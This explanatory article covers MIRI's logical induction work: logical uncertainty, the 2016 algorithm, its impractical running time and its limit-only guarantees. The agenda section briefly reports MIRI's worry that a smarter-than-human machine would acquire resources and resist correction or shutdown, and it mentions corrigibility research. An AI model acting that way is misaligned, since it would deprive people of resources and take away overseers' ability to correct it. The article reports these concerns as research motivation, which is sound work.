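# Logical induction: the case that it is impractical, and the decline of agent foundations research at MIRI

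## What MIRI wanted from a theory of mathematical uncertainty, up to 2016

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe, published it in September 2016. It was part of what MIRI called agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of how an ideal but physically limited agent should reason and decide. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proved that the method has many attractive properties, and described it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Critics agreed that it was impractical. They objected that nobody could run the algorithm at a useful scale, that its guarantees held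 only in the limit of unending computation, and that it had little bearing on systems built by deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. MIRI later withdrew from agent foundations, and the team that did the work left in 2024.

### Logical uncertainty

Someone who knows exactly what program a computer runs can still be unsure of its output in two ways. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and the person has not done the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to distinguish empirical uncertainty, which only observation can reduce, from logical uncertainty, which a reasoner can reduce by thinking for longer.

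Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about a coin flip, but not about an uncomputed digit of pi. One of its laws says that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, or Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In standard logic an implication holds whenever its conclusion is true, so if φ is true, "1+1=2" implies φ, and a reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the probability of φ must be zero. Someone who hasn't computed the digit should sensibly answer about 10 percent, but that breaks the law in both cases. The theory describes only reasoners who already know every consequence of what they know, a condition that philosophers call logical omniscience.

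People reason under logical uncertainty all the time, and often well. Yuan (2016) notes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that a reasonable guess at the chance that a large number N is prime, before anyone has tried dividing it by anything, is 1 in ln N, the natural logarithm of N. For a hundred-digit number that is roughly 1 in 230, although nothing about the number is random. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives a more practical example. A program has to choose between two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular set of data. Running both would show which is faster, but would defeat the purpose of choosing. The program has the information that quicksort is usually faster, but probability theory has no rule for using that information.

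### The Dutch book argument

The usual defence of the probability laws is a betting argument, which Frank Ramsey published in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. It treats a probability as a price, so someone who gives a statement probability 0.6 will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If they also price the statement's negation at 60 cents, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20 cents whether or not the statement is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and prices that obey the probability laws never allow one.

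In mathematics, the Dutch book argument sets too high a standard. Suppose a reasoner who hasn't computed a digit will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can buy the ticket if it is a 7 and sell it if it isn't, and cannot lose. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so complete safety from Dutch books requires logical omniscience. Eells, and Ian Hacking before him in 1967, wanted a weaker requirement. MIRI's researchers eventually found one by limiting the bookmaker to betting strategies that a computer can generate in polynomial time. They required that no such strategy be able to win without limit while risking only a limited amount.

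A quantity is computable if some program produces it after finitely many steps, with no limit on how many. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. If the input has length n = 100, a program that needs n³ steps needs a million of them. One that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second, though the quantity it produces is still computable.

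### Solomonoff induction

MIRI's researchers thought a good answer might look like the ideal method Ray Solomonoff described in 1964 for predicting a sequence of ones and zeros. The method treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the source of the sequence and gives short programs more weight than long ones. It discards each program whose output conflicts with the bits seen so far, then predicts the next bit by taking a weighted vote of the rest. It predicts at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error. No computer can carry it out, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever print its next bit.

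Even this ideal can't be extended to mathematics by listing all the sentences of arithmetic in order, writing 1 for each true sentence and 0 for each false one, and having Solomonoff's method predict the list. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, explains why. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, contains infinitely many axioms of induction, and the method treats them as independent guesses. If each had a probability of one half, the probability that a hundred of them were all true would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and the probability that all of them were true would be zero. A reasoner cannot learn from an event to which it gave probability zero, so this one could never accept the axioms of arithmetic.

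### The agent foundations agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the research programme that included this problem. They worried that a machine more intelligent than people would, by default, acquire resources that people need and resist attempts to correct it, since both help with nearly any goal. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to get the agent to cooperate while its programmers fix their mistakes. Most of the problems that looked ready for mathematical work fell under the first question. MIRI and its funders came to call that part of the programme highly reliable agent design, or HRAD.

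It had four topics. Realistic world-models concerned induction by a machine that is part of the world it predicts. Solomonoff's predictor stands outside its world, and nobody had formulated the induction problem for a machine inside one. This topic also covered how a machine could pursue a goal that programmers had defined in terms of atoms once its model of physics no longer contained atoms. Decision theory dealt with actions not taken. A deterministic program will do only one thing, and it is unclear what it means to ask what would have happened had it done another. The example given was an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, although the two must make the same move. Vingean reflection,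 named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, concerned an agent that has to decide whether to trust a successor smarter than itself, whose actions it cannot work out beforehand.

The remaining topic was logical uncertainty. The authors thought a theory of it was necessary for two of the others, the induction problem of an embedded machine and reasoning about actions not taken. Soares went further and described the whole problem of AI as a case of logical uncertainty. If a function f takes a machine's next action and returns how good the universe will be if the machine takes it, then choosing well means finding an input that makes f large, even though nobody could ever compute f in full. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a companion paper on the subject, said that no satisfactory theory yet existed.

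Outside HRAD, the agenda covered corrigibility (designing agents with no incentive to prevent their own correction or shutdown) and value learning (getting a machine to infer what its operators want). In July 2015 MIRI had a research team of only three people for all this work.

### The case for a theory that nobody would run

MIRI never expected engineers to run its ideal reasoner on a machine. The purpose of a formal theory, MIRI (2015) wrote, "is not to run the resulting algorithms". Its favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had to be a hoax, because each step in a calculating machine follows of necessity from the one before, and in chess no move does. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong about what machines could do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess by working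 through the entire tree of possible moves. No computer could search that whole tree in practice, and Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997 without doing so. But MIRI argued that someone with Poe's understanding was in no position to start writing chess programs, since trees and backtracking search are the ideas that practical programs approximate.

MIRI therefore chose to work on problems that would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. One example was writing a program that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody could do this, even with a computer the size of Jupiter, because nobody knew how to build a model of the world in which the program could look up how much diamond there is. In contrast, a program with enough computing power could recognise objects in pictures by trying every hypothesis, so MIRI counted that problem as solved in principle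 and left it to the rest of the field. It regarded deep learning as a powerful tool for problems of this second kind, which researchers already knew how to solve by brute force.

The safety argument for theory began with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by mutation and selection, to evolve an oscillator on a circuit board. One of the evolved circuits used the board's tracks as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing would not be enough for a system that might find strategies its designers had never imagined. To be confident in such a system, they argued, people would need a precise statement of the problem it is meant to solve and an explanation of why it solves that problem.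 The explanation had to wait until such systems existed, but researchers could start on the problem statement straight away, and a theory of logical uncertainty was to be part of it.

MIRI's researchers argued against leaving the theory to future AI systems. They accepted that a capable machine could take over much of the research, but thought it would be risky to ask one to find good ways of revising its confidence in claims before people understood what "good" meant in that context. They also admitted that application has often preceded theory, and that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superhuman intelligence. But they doubted that anyone could then align such systems, that is, make them reliably pursue goals in the human interest.

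The chess story supports the case less well than MIRI supposed. Chess is a finite game with fixed rules, and in the same paper Shannon went on to practical approximations, such as searching a few moves ahead and counting the pieces, so he could see how to get from the ideal to a working machine. MIRI's researchers were postponing that step until somebody had built an advanced AI system, and they were betting that their idealized theory would apply to it. Replying to outside reviewers in September 2016, Soares named two beliefs behind the bet: that aligning very capable systems would be extremely hard without a principled understanding of how they reason, and that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. He also wrote that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic as a toy setting because mathematicians already had tools for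 writing down claims about what a program will do.

### Proposals before 2016

The statistician I. J. Good saw in 1950 that the probability laws presuppose logical omniscience, and he proposed a weaker consistency condition for limited reasoners. Hacking offered another in 1967. In the simplest version of this approach, a reasoner may ignore an implication until somebody has proved it. That removes the absurdity about the digit of pi but leaves open the original question of what probability the digit should have in the meantime.

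In 1964, Haim Gaifman gave the standard account of the probabilities that a reasoner should eventually assign to mathematical sentences. An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if, among other things, logically equivalent sentences get equal probabilities and a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Gaifman showed that coherent assignments correspond exactly to probability distributions over the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. He also proposed that a good reasoner who has checked more and more instances of a true general claim ("every number has property P") should approach certainty that the claim is true. But an assignment that is coherent given a set of axioms gives probability 1 to every theorem, including the output of every computation that finishes, so it describes the beliefs of a reasoner who has had unlimited time to think.

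Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, tried to combine this with Solomonoff's idea. This is difficult because Solomonoff's programs print their bits in sequence, whereas the consequences of a set of axioms come out in no predictable order, and no procedure can decide in general whether a given sentence is among them. Demski's method builds a random theory by drawing one sentence after another and keeping those consistent with the sentences already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A program can approximate these probabilities ever more closely, but according to Soares, the proposal gives the axioms of Peano arithmetic probability zero, for the same reason that Solomonoff's method does. Garrabrant's series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* modifies the proposal by drawing random programs instead of random sentences. A single program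 can print an infinite list of axioms, so the axioms no longer have to be drawn one by one.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012, journal version 2013), Hutter, Ng and colleagues set the more ambitious goal of finding probabilities that agree with logic and also satisfy Gaifman's condition on general claims, and they proved that such probabilities exist. They illustrated the result with the puzzle of the black ravens. A reasoner that treats each raven's colour as a separate coin toss will, after seeing a million black ravens, still give the next one a probability of one half of being black, and will remain certain that a non-black raven exists. Under the paper's probabilities, belief that all ravens are black climbs towards 1 as black ravens accumulate. However, nobody could calculate these probabilities. Hutter and colleagues called their example of a reasoning agent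 "fictitious, since many operations are incomputable", and left its approximation as an open problem.

At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a result that MIRI released the next year in *New report* (2014). Suppose a computable method eventually assigns high probability to every true claim of the form "for every x, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each instance. Sawin and Demski showed that, under some mild conditions of coherence, any such method will eventually give very low probability to some short, true claims of the next level of complexity, "for every x there is a y such that...". (That there are infinitely many primes is a claim of this form: for every number there is a larger prime.) It follows that no program can approximate the probabilities in the 2013 proposal, even one that runs forever and can revise its answers any number of times.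 A computable theory therefore had to drop some requirement, and Garrabrant and colleagues later dropped Gaifman's condition.

MIRI therefore saw computability as progress in itself. When an outside reviewer complained in 2016 that a MIRI algorithm would need exponential time, Soares answered that "we're not looking for practical algorithms". The existing ideals of induction were uncomputable and still didn't cover mathematics, so he took "doubly exponential" mainly to mean "computable".

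By the spring of 2016 the group had two computable methods, each of which solved half of the problem. One, inductive coherence, learned logical relations between claims. Given a series of programs, and a pair of claims about each one, that it outputs an odd number and that it outputs an even number, the method would learn that the two claims exclude each other and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 1, before it could run the programs. The other method learned frequencies, and would settle on a probability of about 10 percent that a distant digit of pi is a 7. MIRI reported that neither method helped with the other's problem and that the two looked hard to reconcile. It left open whether a single algorithm could learn both logical relations and frequencies.

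## The logical induction algorithm of September 2016 and what it costs to run

In September 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues published a single algorithm, LIA, that learns both. They derived both abilities, and many others, from one requirement on a reasoner's probabilities, which they named the logical induction criterion. They used LIA to prove that a computer can meet this criterion. They chose its definitions to keep the theory clear and did not try to make the program fast.

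### The criterion

The setting is a betting market that runs for infinitely many days. Each day the reasoner puts a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence of a formal language. Shares in a sentence pay out like the $1 tickets of the Dutch book argument, and the reasoner must buy or sell as many as others want at the listed price. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, called this a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

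The market gets new facts from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. LIA receives only statements such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true". Each number stands for a sentence that cannot be split further at an "and", "or" or "not", and the process conveys nothing about what that sentence means.

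A trader is a program that bets against the market. On day n it may compute for a time polynomial in n, and it must produce a formula that sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on prices up to and including that day's. Suppose a sentence φ costs 40 cents and its double negation, "it is not the case that not φ", costs 50 cents. One simple trader buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the price gap. It buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel whether or not φ is true, so the trader makes a cent without analyzing what φ means.

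Many bets never settle, because the theory can neither prove nor refute the sentence, so the criterion needs a way to value unsettled shares. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. On day n a world is plausible if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true. Each plausible world gives some value to everything the trader has bought and sold. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

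{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, W is a world plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here Tᵢ is the trade on day i, including the cash that changed hands, and W(…) is its worth in world W.

Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked at most 50 cents times t by then. It earns 50 cents a day forever after, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. If it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The lower bound excludes traders that keep raising the stakes. A trader that buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 and then 1,000, makes money every round,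 but it doesn't count as exploiting the market because its possible losses have no limit.

A market, which is a sequence of prices, meets the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, written later by one of the paper's authors, calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary". Restricting traders to n² steps, for example, would make the market easier to compute, but it would miss more patterns. The time limit applies only to the traders. The criterion does not limit how long the reasoner may take to set prices that no such trader can exploit.

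### Why trades must be continuous

A trader submits its formula before the day's prices are set, and LIA sets them by computing what the trader would do at different prices. The prices and trades therefore depend on each other. The logician Kurt Gödel's method of constructing self-referring sentences makes it possible to write "my price on day n is below 50 cents" in arithmetic. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, so traders should buy. Otherwise, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing, so they should sell. A trader that follows this rule, buying or selling one share, profits at every possible price.

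Garrabrant and colleagues removed the difficulty by requiring that trades vary continuously with prices. A trader may buy a full share at 49 cents and sell a full share at 51 cents, but between those prices its order must change gradually from buying to selling, so at some price, in this case 50 cents, it trades nothing. In effect, traders see prices only to limited precision. They enforced this rule by limiting traders to formulas that combine prices and fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that can never divide by zero.

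With many sentences, a trade in one may depend on the prices of all the others, so LIA has to find a whole list of prices at once. For this the authors used Brouwer's fixed point theorem. If a continuous function sends every point of a cube, of any dimension, to a point of the same cube, at least one point stays where it is. The cube here contains all possible price lists for the sentences traded that day, with one dimension per sentence. The function moves each price p by the number of shares x that the trader would buy at that list of prices, and stops at the limits:

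new price = max(0, min(1, p + x)).

A fixed point of the function gives what the proof needs, even though adding shares to dollars looks odd. If the trader buys a sentence at that point, its price must already be $1, since otherwise the function would raise it. If the trader sells, the price must be $0. Nobody can profit by buying at $1 or selling at $0, so the trader gains in no world. The argument works for nearly any collection of traders. Andrew Critch, one of the five authors, listed this in his slides on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues among the things that had turned out more feasible than one might think.

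### TradingFirm, Budgeter and MarketMaker

LIA has to defeat infinitely many traders but can simulate only finitely many on any day. TradingFirm, the first of its subroutines, combines them into one. It needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time. TradingFirm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid trading formula by then, the pair makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears in this list. Trader k joins the firm on day k, so on day n the firm has n traders.

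Budgeter prevents a reckless trader from ruining the firm. Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, it checks the trader's record in every plausible world. If the trader has already lost b dollars in one of them, Budgeter cancels all the trader's further trades. Otherwise it shrinks the day's trade so that the total loss can't exceed b dollars in any plausible world. Suppose a trader with a budget of $3 is down $1 in some world, and its next trade would lose $5 there. It can lose only $2 more, so Budgeter scales the whole trade down to two fifths of its size.

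A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, but nobody can compute that limit in advance. TradingFirm therefore includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget, and gives the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). It can combine the trades of infinitely many copies because, on any given day, budgets above some size could not yet have restricted any trader. Each trader's copies with budgets above that size make identical trades, so TradingFirm adds up their weights in one step. Since a copy with budget b can never lose more than b dollars, the weighted losses of all the copies together never exceed $2.

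MarketMaker sets the prices. It takes the firm's combined formula for day n and searches through all lists of rational prices, one after another, until it finds one at which the firm would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. This search always ends. A fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a program cannot write down in full, but because the trades are continuous, some list of rational prices close to the fixed point will meet the condition. Sentences the firm doesn't trade that day get a price of zero.

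The whole algorithm fits on one line:

LIAₙ = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁), LIA₁, …, LIAₙ₋₁).

The firm can gain at most half a dollar on day 1, a quarter on day 2 and so on, so its total gain stays below $1. Suppose that trader number 10 in the list exploited the prices, with losses that never reach $5. Its copy with a budget of $5 has weight 2^(−15), or 1 in 32,768. In every plausible world, the firm is worth at least this fraction of the copy's worth, minus the $2 that the other copies might lose. Since the firm's worth stays below $1, the copy's must stay below 3 × 32,768 dollars, or $98,304. Exploiting the market requires winnings without a ceiling, so trader 10 does not exploit it. The same argument works for every trader, with a ceiling that grows exponentially with the trader's place in the list.

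### What follows from the criterion

"Logical Induction" proves each property in the same way, by showing that if the prices lacked it, some polynomial-time trader could make unlimited money from the failure. One of these properties is provability induction. If a polynomial-time program can write down an endless sequence of theorems, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For instance, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. Each individual claim, "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program. A logical inductor learns to price the nth claim near $1 by day n, even if the run would take until day 2ⁿ to finish.

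If the prices of such claims kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, hold it until the deductive process confirmed the claim, and then repeat this with the next claim priced below 90 cents. It would never have more than a dollar at risk, and it would make at least 10 cents on each of an endless series of trades. The theorem gives no date by which the prices must become accurate, and "Logical Induction" proves that no program can compute one for provable sentences in general.

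The algorithm also learns both frequencies and logical relations between claims, whereas MIRI's methods of spring 2016 could each learn only one of these. The paper's example for frequencies uses digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing the digits is hopeless. If no efficient rule can pick out a group of these digits in which 7 is more or less common than one in ten, the probability the algorithm assigns to a 7 approaches 10 percent.

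The market can also price the self-referring sentence "my price on day n is below 50 cents." Its price approaches 50 cents as n grows, eventually getting so close that no polynomial-time trader can profit from guessing which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

### The cost of a single day

MarketMaker's search takes up much of the algorithm's computing time. Suppose that on one day the traders deal in only 20 sentences and MarketMaker considers only prices in whole cents. Each sentence has 101 possible prices, from 0 to 100 cents, so there are 101²⁰ price lists, or about 10⁴⁰. For each list, MarketMaker checks the firm's gain in every world, and 20 sentences can be true or false in 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The full search therefore takes about 10⁴⁶ checks. A computer making a billion billion checks a second would need about 30 billion times the age of the universe to finish.

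A better implementation could avoid some of this work. MarketMaker stops at the first list that passes, and may find it early. It also doesn't need to check all million worlds. Because it allows every combination of true and false, including inconsistent ones, the world most favourable to the trader is the one in which everything the trader bought is true and everything it sold is false. Checking that world takes about 20 additions. Budgeter can't use this shortcut because it considers only plausible worlds, so to find out how much a trader could lose, it has to determine which combinations of truth values are consistent with the theorems published so far. This includes the problem of deciding whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. NP-complete problems are a large family of search problems that are all believed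 to be intractable in the worst case. There are also still 10⁴⁰ possible price lists, and each further sentence multiplies their number by about a hundred.

LIA has no definite running time, though people often describe it as having a known, astronomical one. The runtime depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists traders and the order in which MarketMaker lists rational numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues fix neither order, so they call the runtime "underspecified".

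The order in which MarketMaker tries fractions affects how long its search takes, even with one sentence and one trader. Suppose the trader treats 1/3 of a dollar as the fair price and buys 1/3 − p shares at price p, selling when that number is negative. At 33 cents it buys 1/300 of a share and could gain about 0.22 cents. MarketMaker allows a gain of 2^(−8) dollars on day 8, about 0.39 cents, so 33 cents is acceptable. On day 9 the limit falls to 0.195 cents, and no price in whole cents meets it. If MarketMaker tries decimals of increasing length, it must then go to tenths of a cent, and by day 13 to hundredths. If it starts with small denominators instead, it reaches 1/3 almost immediately on every day.

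The order of the traders can matter far more. Somewhere in TradingFirm's list is a program that never stops, paired with the polynomial n¹⁰⁰. If this pair is third in the list, TradingFirm runs the program for 3¹⁰⁰ steps, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, on day 3 before stopping it. If the pair is in trillionth place, it requires no computation until day one trillion. "Logical Induction" predicts some trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices need to settle, but leaves the size of that trade-off as an open problem. A good ordering would be unlikely to make LIA practical, but its running time depends on the version, so anyone who quotes one needs to specify which version they mean.

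### How hard it is to find a fixed point

Results in complexity theory suggest that the brute-force search would be hard to replace with a fast method. The search is for an approximate Brouwer fixed point, and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1994 that fixed-point problems are complete for a class named PPAD, meaning that a fast method for them would give a fast method for everything in the class. The problem that defines PPAD concerns a network of one-way paths that is too large to draw. A small program gives the stops before and after any given stop. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another endpoint anywhere in the network. One must exist, since every path that starts has to end, but walking to it may take exponentially many steps. Computer scientists generally regard PPAD-completeness as strong evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time solution.

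Fixed points remain hard to find even when the problem looks much smaller. According to *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020), the problem is already hard in two dimensions, even for functions made of simple arithmetic. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that in many dimensions it is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class PPAD, even when the permitted error is a fixed constant. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) contrast this with Papadimitriou's original result, which concerned few dimensions and a small error. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) established that, in a version of the problem on a grid, the difficulty is essentially independent of the grid's shape or dimension.

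These results carry over to MarketMaker because it must solve the same problem in another form. Let f be a continuous function from the cube to itself, built from operations that traders may use. Let a trader buy f(p)ᵢ − pᵢ shares of sentence i, where p is the list of prices. Since f(p) stays in the cube, the number of shares in each order is at most the number of dollars the sentence's price could still move in that direction. The trader's possible gain on each sentence is therefore at least the square of its order. If MarketMaker finds prices at which the total possible gain is at most δ, f moves those prices by at most √δ, so they are an approximate fixed point of f. Any general method for doing MarketMaker's job would therefore solve PPAD-complete problems.

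MarketMaker's own method makes little use of what is in the trader's formula and just evaluates it at one price list after another. Researchers have proved limits on methods that can only evaluate a function at chosen points, and these limits don't depend on any unproven assumption about complexity. *On Communication Complexity of Fixed Point Computation* (2019) traces them to Hirsch and colleagues, who showed in 1989 that the number of evaluations must grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and to Yakov Babichenko, who extended the limits to randomized methods.

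These results concern the worst case, whereas LIA only has to handle the mixtures of traders that TradingFirm produces, in which most traders have tiny weights. The results also don't rule out a logical inductor that sets its prices by some other method. But they make it unlikely that anyone will speed up LIA by finding a fast, general replacement for MarketMaker.

### What the authors conceded

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and have "abysmal runtime". They listed seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and reported that their algorithm, LIA, had twelve of them but lacked others, including efficiency. Critch's slides had set a goal of polynomial, preferably quadratic, running time.

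LIA also provides no way to direct effort at a chosen question, which "Logical Induction" lists as a separate failure. Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, might want LIA to concentrate on related sentences, but the paper sees "no obvious mechanism for steering its deliberations". On day n, LIA prices whatever sentences its first n traders trade, and the order of the traders is unrelated to what anyone wants to know. A faster computer would not change this. The defect is arguably worse than slowness in a theory meant to help explain how a limited agent should reason, because deciding what to think about is a large part of using limited resources well. The paper suggests that a program with scarce computing power might consult a partly trained logical inductor to learn which facts bear on its question, but calls such ideas "purely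 speculative".

"Logical Induction" defends its algorithm by comparing it with Solomonoff's method. Nobody can run that method either, but statistics and machine learning commonly use its pattern of a weighted vote among many experts, and programs that combine several predictors often do very well. The paper expresses the hope that logical induction will supply a similar pattern for reasoning about logic. The algorithm's experts bet against any inconsistency they find in the combined forecast and don't have to make predictions of their own, so an expert that knows only that the prices of a sentence and its negation should add up to $1 can still improve the forecast. The comparison shows that an impractical ideal can resemble useful programs, but it doesn't show that the ideal led anyone to them. The works the paper cites on this point survey the methods and don't trace their origins.

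### The experiment they left open

"Logical Induction" ends its list of open questions with a proposal for testing whether the algorithm's general design would work on a real computer. A researcher would choose a limited domain of reasoning and replace TradingFirm's endless list with a collection of very simple traders, whose running time is constant or grows only in proportion to the day number. The researcher would also replace MarketMaker's exhaustive search with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most reduces the error. The error could be the most that the combined traders would gain in any world. Whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns, "given sufficient insight and tweaking", was in the paper's words "an empirical question" that "remains to be tested".

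The proposed program would give up the guarantees that make LIA interesting. A fixed set of simple traders can correct only the mistakes those traders can detect. Gradient descent can also stop at prices that no small adjustment improves but that the traders can still exploit. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* shows that the problems gradient descent can solve on a bounded region are those in both PPAD and PLS, a class of problems solvable by moving to a better neighbouring answer until none is left. So unless PLS contains all of PPAD, some fixed-point problems cannot be recast as gradient descent. However, neural networks also pose hard optimization problems in the worst case, and engineers train them by gradient descent every day, so a theorem of this kind could not settle in advance how often the program would stop at exploitable prices.

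Programmers can run LIA itself on toy examples. *Logical induction in Python*, a package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, implements the 2016 algorithm directly. Its developer writes that they "prioritized simplicity over efficiency". The sample program makes two updates, on sentences such as "the sky is blue". The package keeps the original design, including the list of traders and the search for prices, both of which the authors' experiment would have replaced.

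## The objection that the guarantees hold only in the limit, 2016 to 2017

The second objection to logical induction concerns its theorems, so a faster way of finding prices would not answer it. Nearly all of the theorems describe what the prices do eventually, without giving a date. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged this in their introduction, writing that the properties hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit".

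The theorem on introspection in "Logical Induction" has the typical form. Suppose that on day n the price of a sentence φₙ lies between two bounds, with a little room to spare. The market then gives a probability above 1 − εₙ to the statement that the price lies between those bounds, for some sequence of errors εₙ that shrinks to zero. The theorem puts no limit on how slowly the errors shrink. It would still hold if every εₙ equalled 1 for the first trillion days, and in all that time the market's probabilities for statements about its own prices might be almost uninformative. The paper's results on how far a market trusts its future prices have the same form.

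### No program can compute the waiting time

No program can compute a general bound on how long a logical inductor takes to become confident in a theorem. This is Proposition 5.5.1 of the paper, and it applies to any logical inductor over a theory strong enough to describe computer programs. Such a bound would be a function f that takes a sentence φ and a tolerance ε and returns a day. If φ is a theorem, its price must stay above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε). If φ isn't a theorem, f may return any day.

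To see why, suppose a program did compute f. For any sentence φ, we could then run two searches side by side. The first looks through all possible proofs for a proof of φ. The second looks for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which φ costs at most 1 − 1/b dollars. For example, if f(φ, 1/100) is 5,000 and φ is a theorem, φ would cost more than 99 cents on every day after day 5,000. A price of 98 cents on day 6,000 would therefore show that φ isn't a theorem.

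Neither search can give a wrong answer, so it remains to show that one of them always ends. If φ is a theorem, the first search finds its proof. If φ isn't a theorem, the second search succeeds because logical inductors are non-dogmatic, which means that the price of a sentence with no proof settles below $1. If the price climbed towards $1, a trader could sell one share as it passed 50 cents, another at 75 cents, another at 87.5 cents and so on. If φ were true, these sales would lose at most $1 in total (50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on). But since φ has no proof, some world in which it is false remains plausible forever, and in that world the trader gains at least 50 cents on each of an endless series of sales. So the price must settle below $1. If it settles at 97 cents, for example, the second search succeeds with b = 50, because it will find a price of 98 cents or less on some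 day after f(φ, 1/50).

Together the two searches would decide, for every sentence, whether it has a proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. Turing's argument was about whether a given program ever stops. If some program could always determine this, a programmer could use it to write another program that predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite. In a theory that proves only truths about whole numbers, "program M stops" has a proof exactly when M stops, so a computable f would also determine whether any given program stops.

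The argument assumes only that a program computes the prices, that the prices of theorems approach $1, and that the prices of other sentences do not. Any algorithm with these features therefore has the same defect as logical induction. However, the proposition concerns only functions that work for all sentences. If a program can decide which sentences in some class have proofs, as it can for sums of whole numbers, the two searches lead to no contradiction, and a computable waiting time for that class may exist.

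### Pointwise and uniform convergence

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the logical induction criterion itself was at fault. The criterion separates traders that can win without limit from those that can't, but it doesn't account for how long the market takes to correct the mistake a trader is profiting from. Theorems derived from the criterion therefore can't be used to determine how long that correction takes.

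Convergence can be pointwise or uniform. Suppose a market acquires infinitely many desirable properties, and property k first holds, to the required accuracy, on day 2ᵏ. The convergence is pointwise because the market eventually acquires each property. It is not uniform, because that would require a single day by which the market had them all. On day 1,000 it has only the first nine, and on any later day it still lacks infinitely many.

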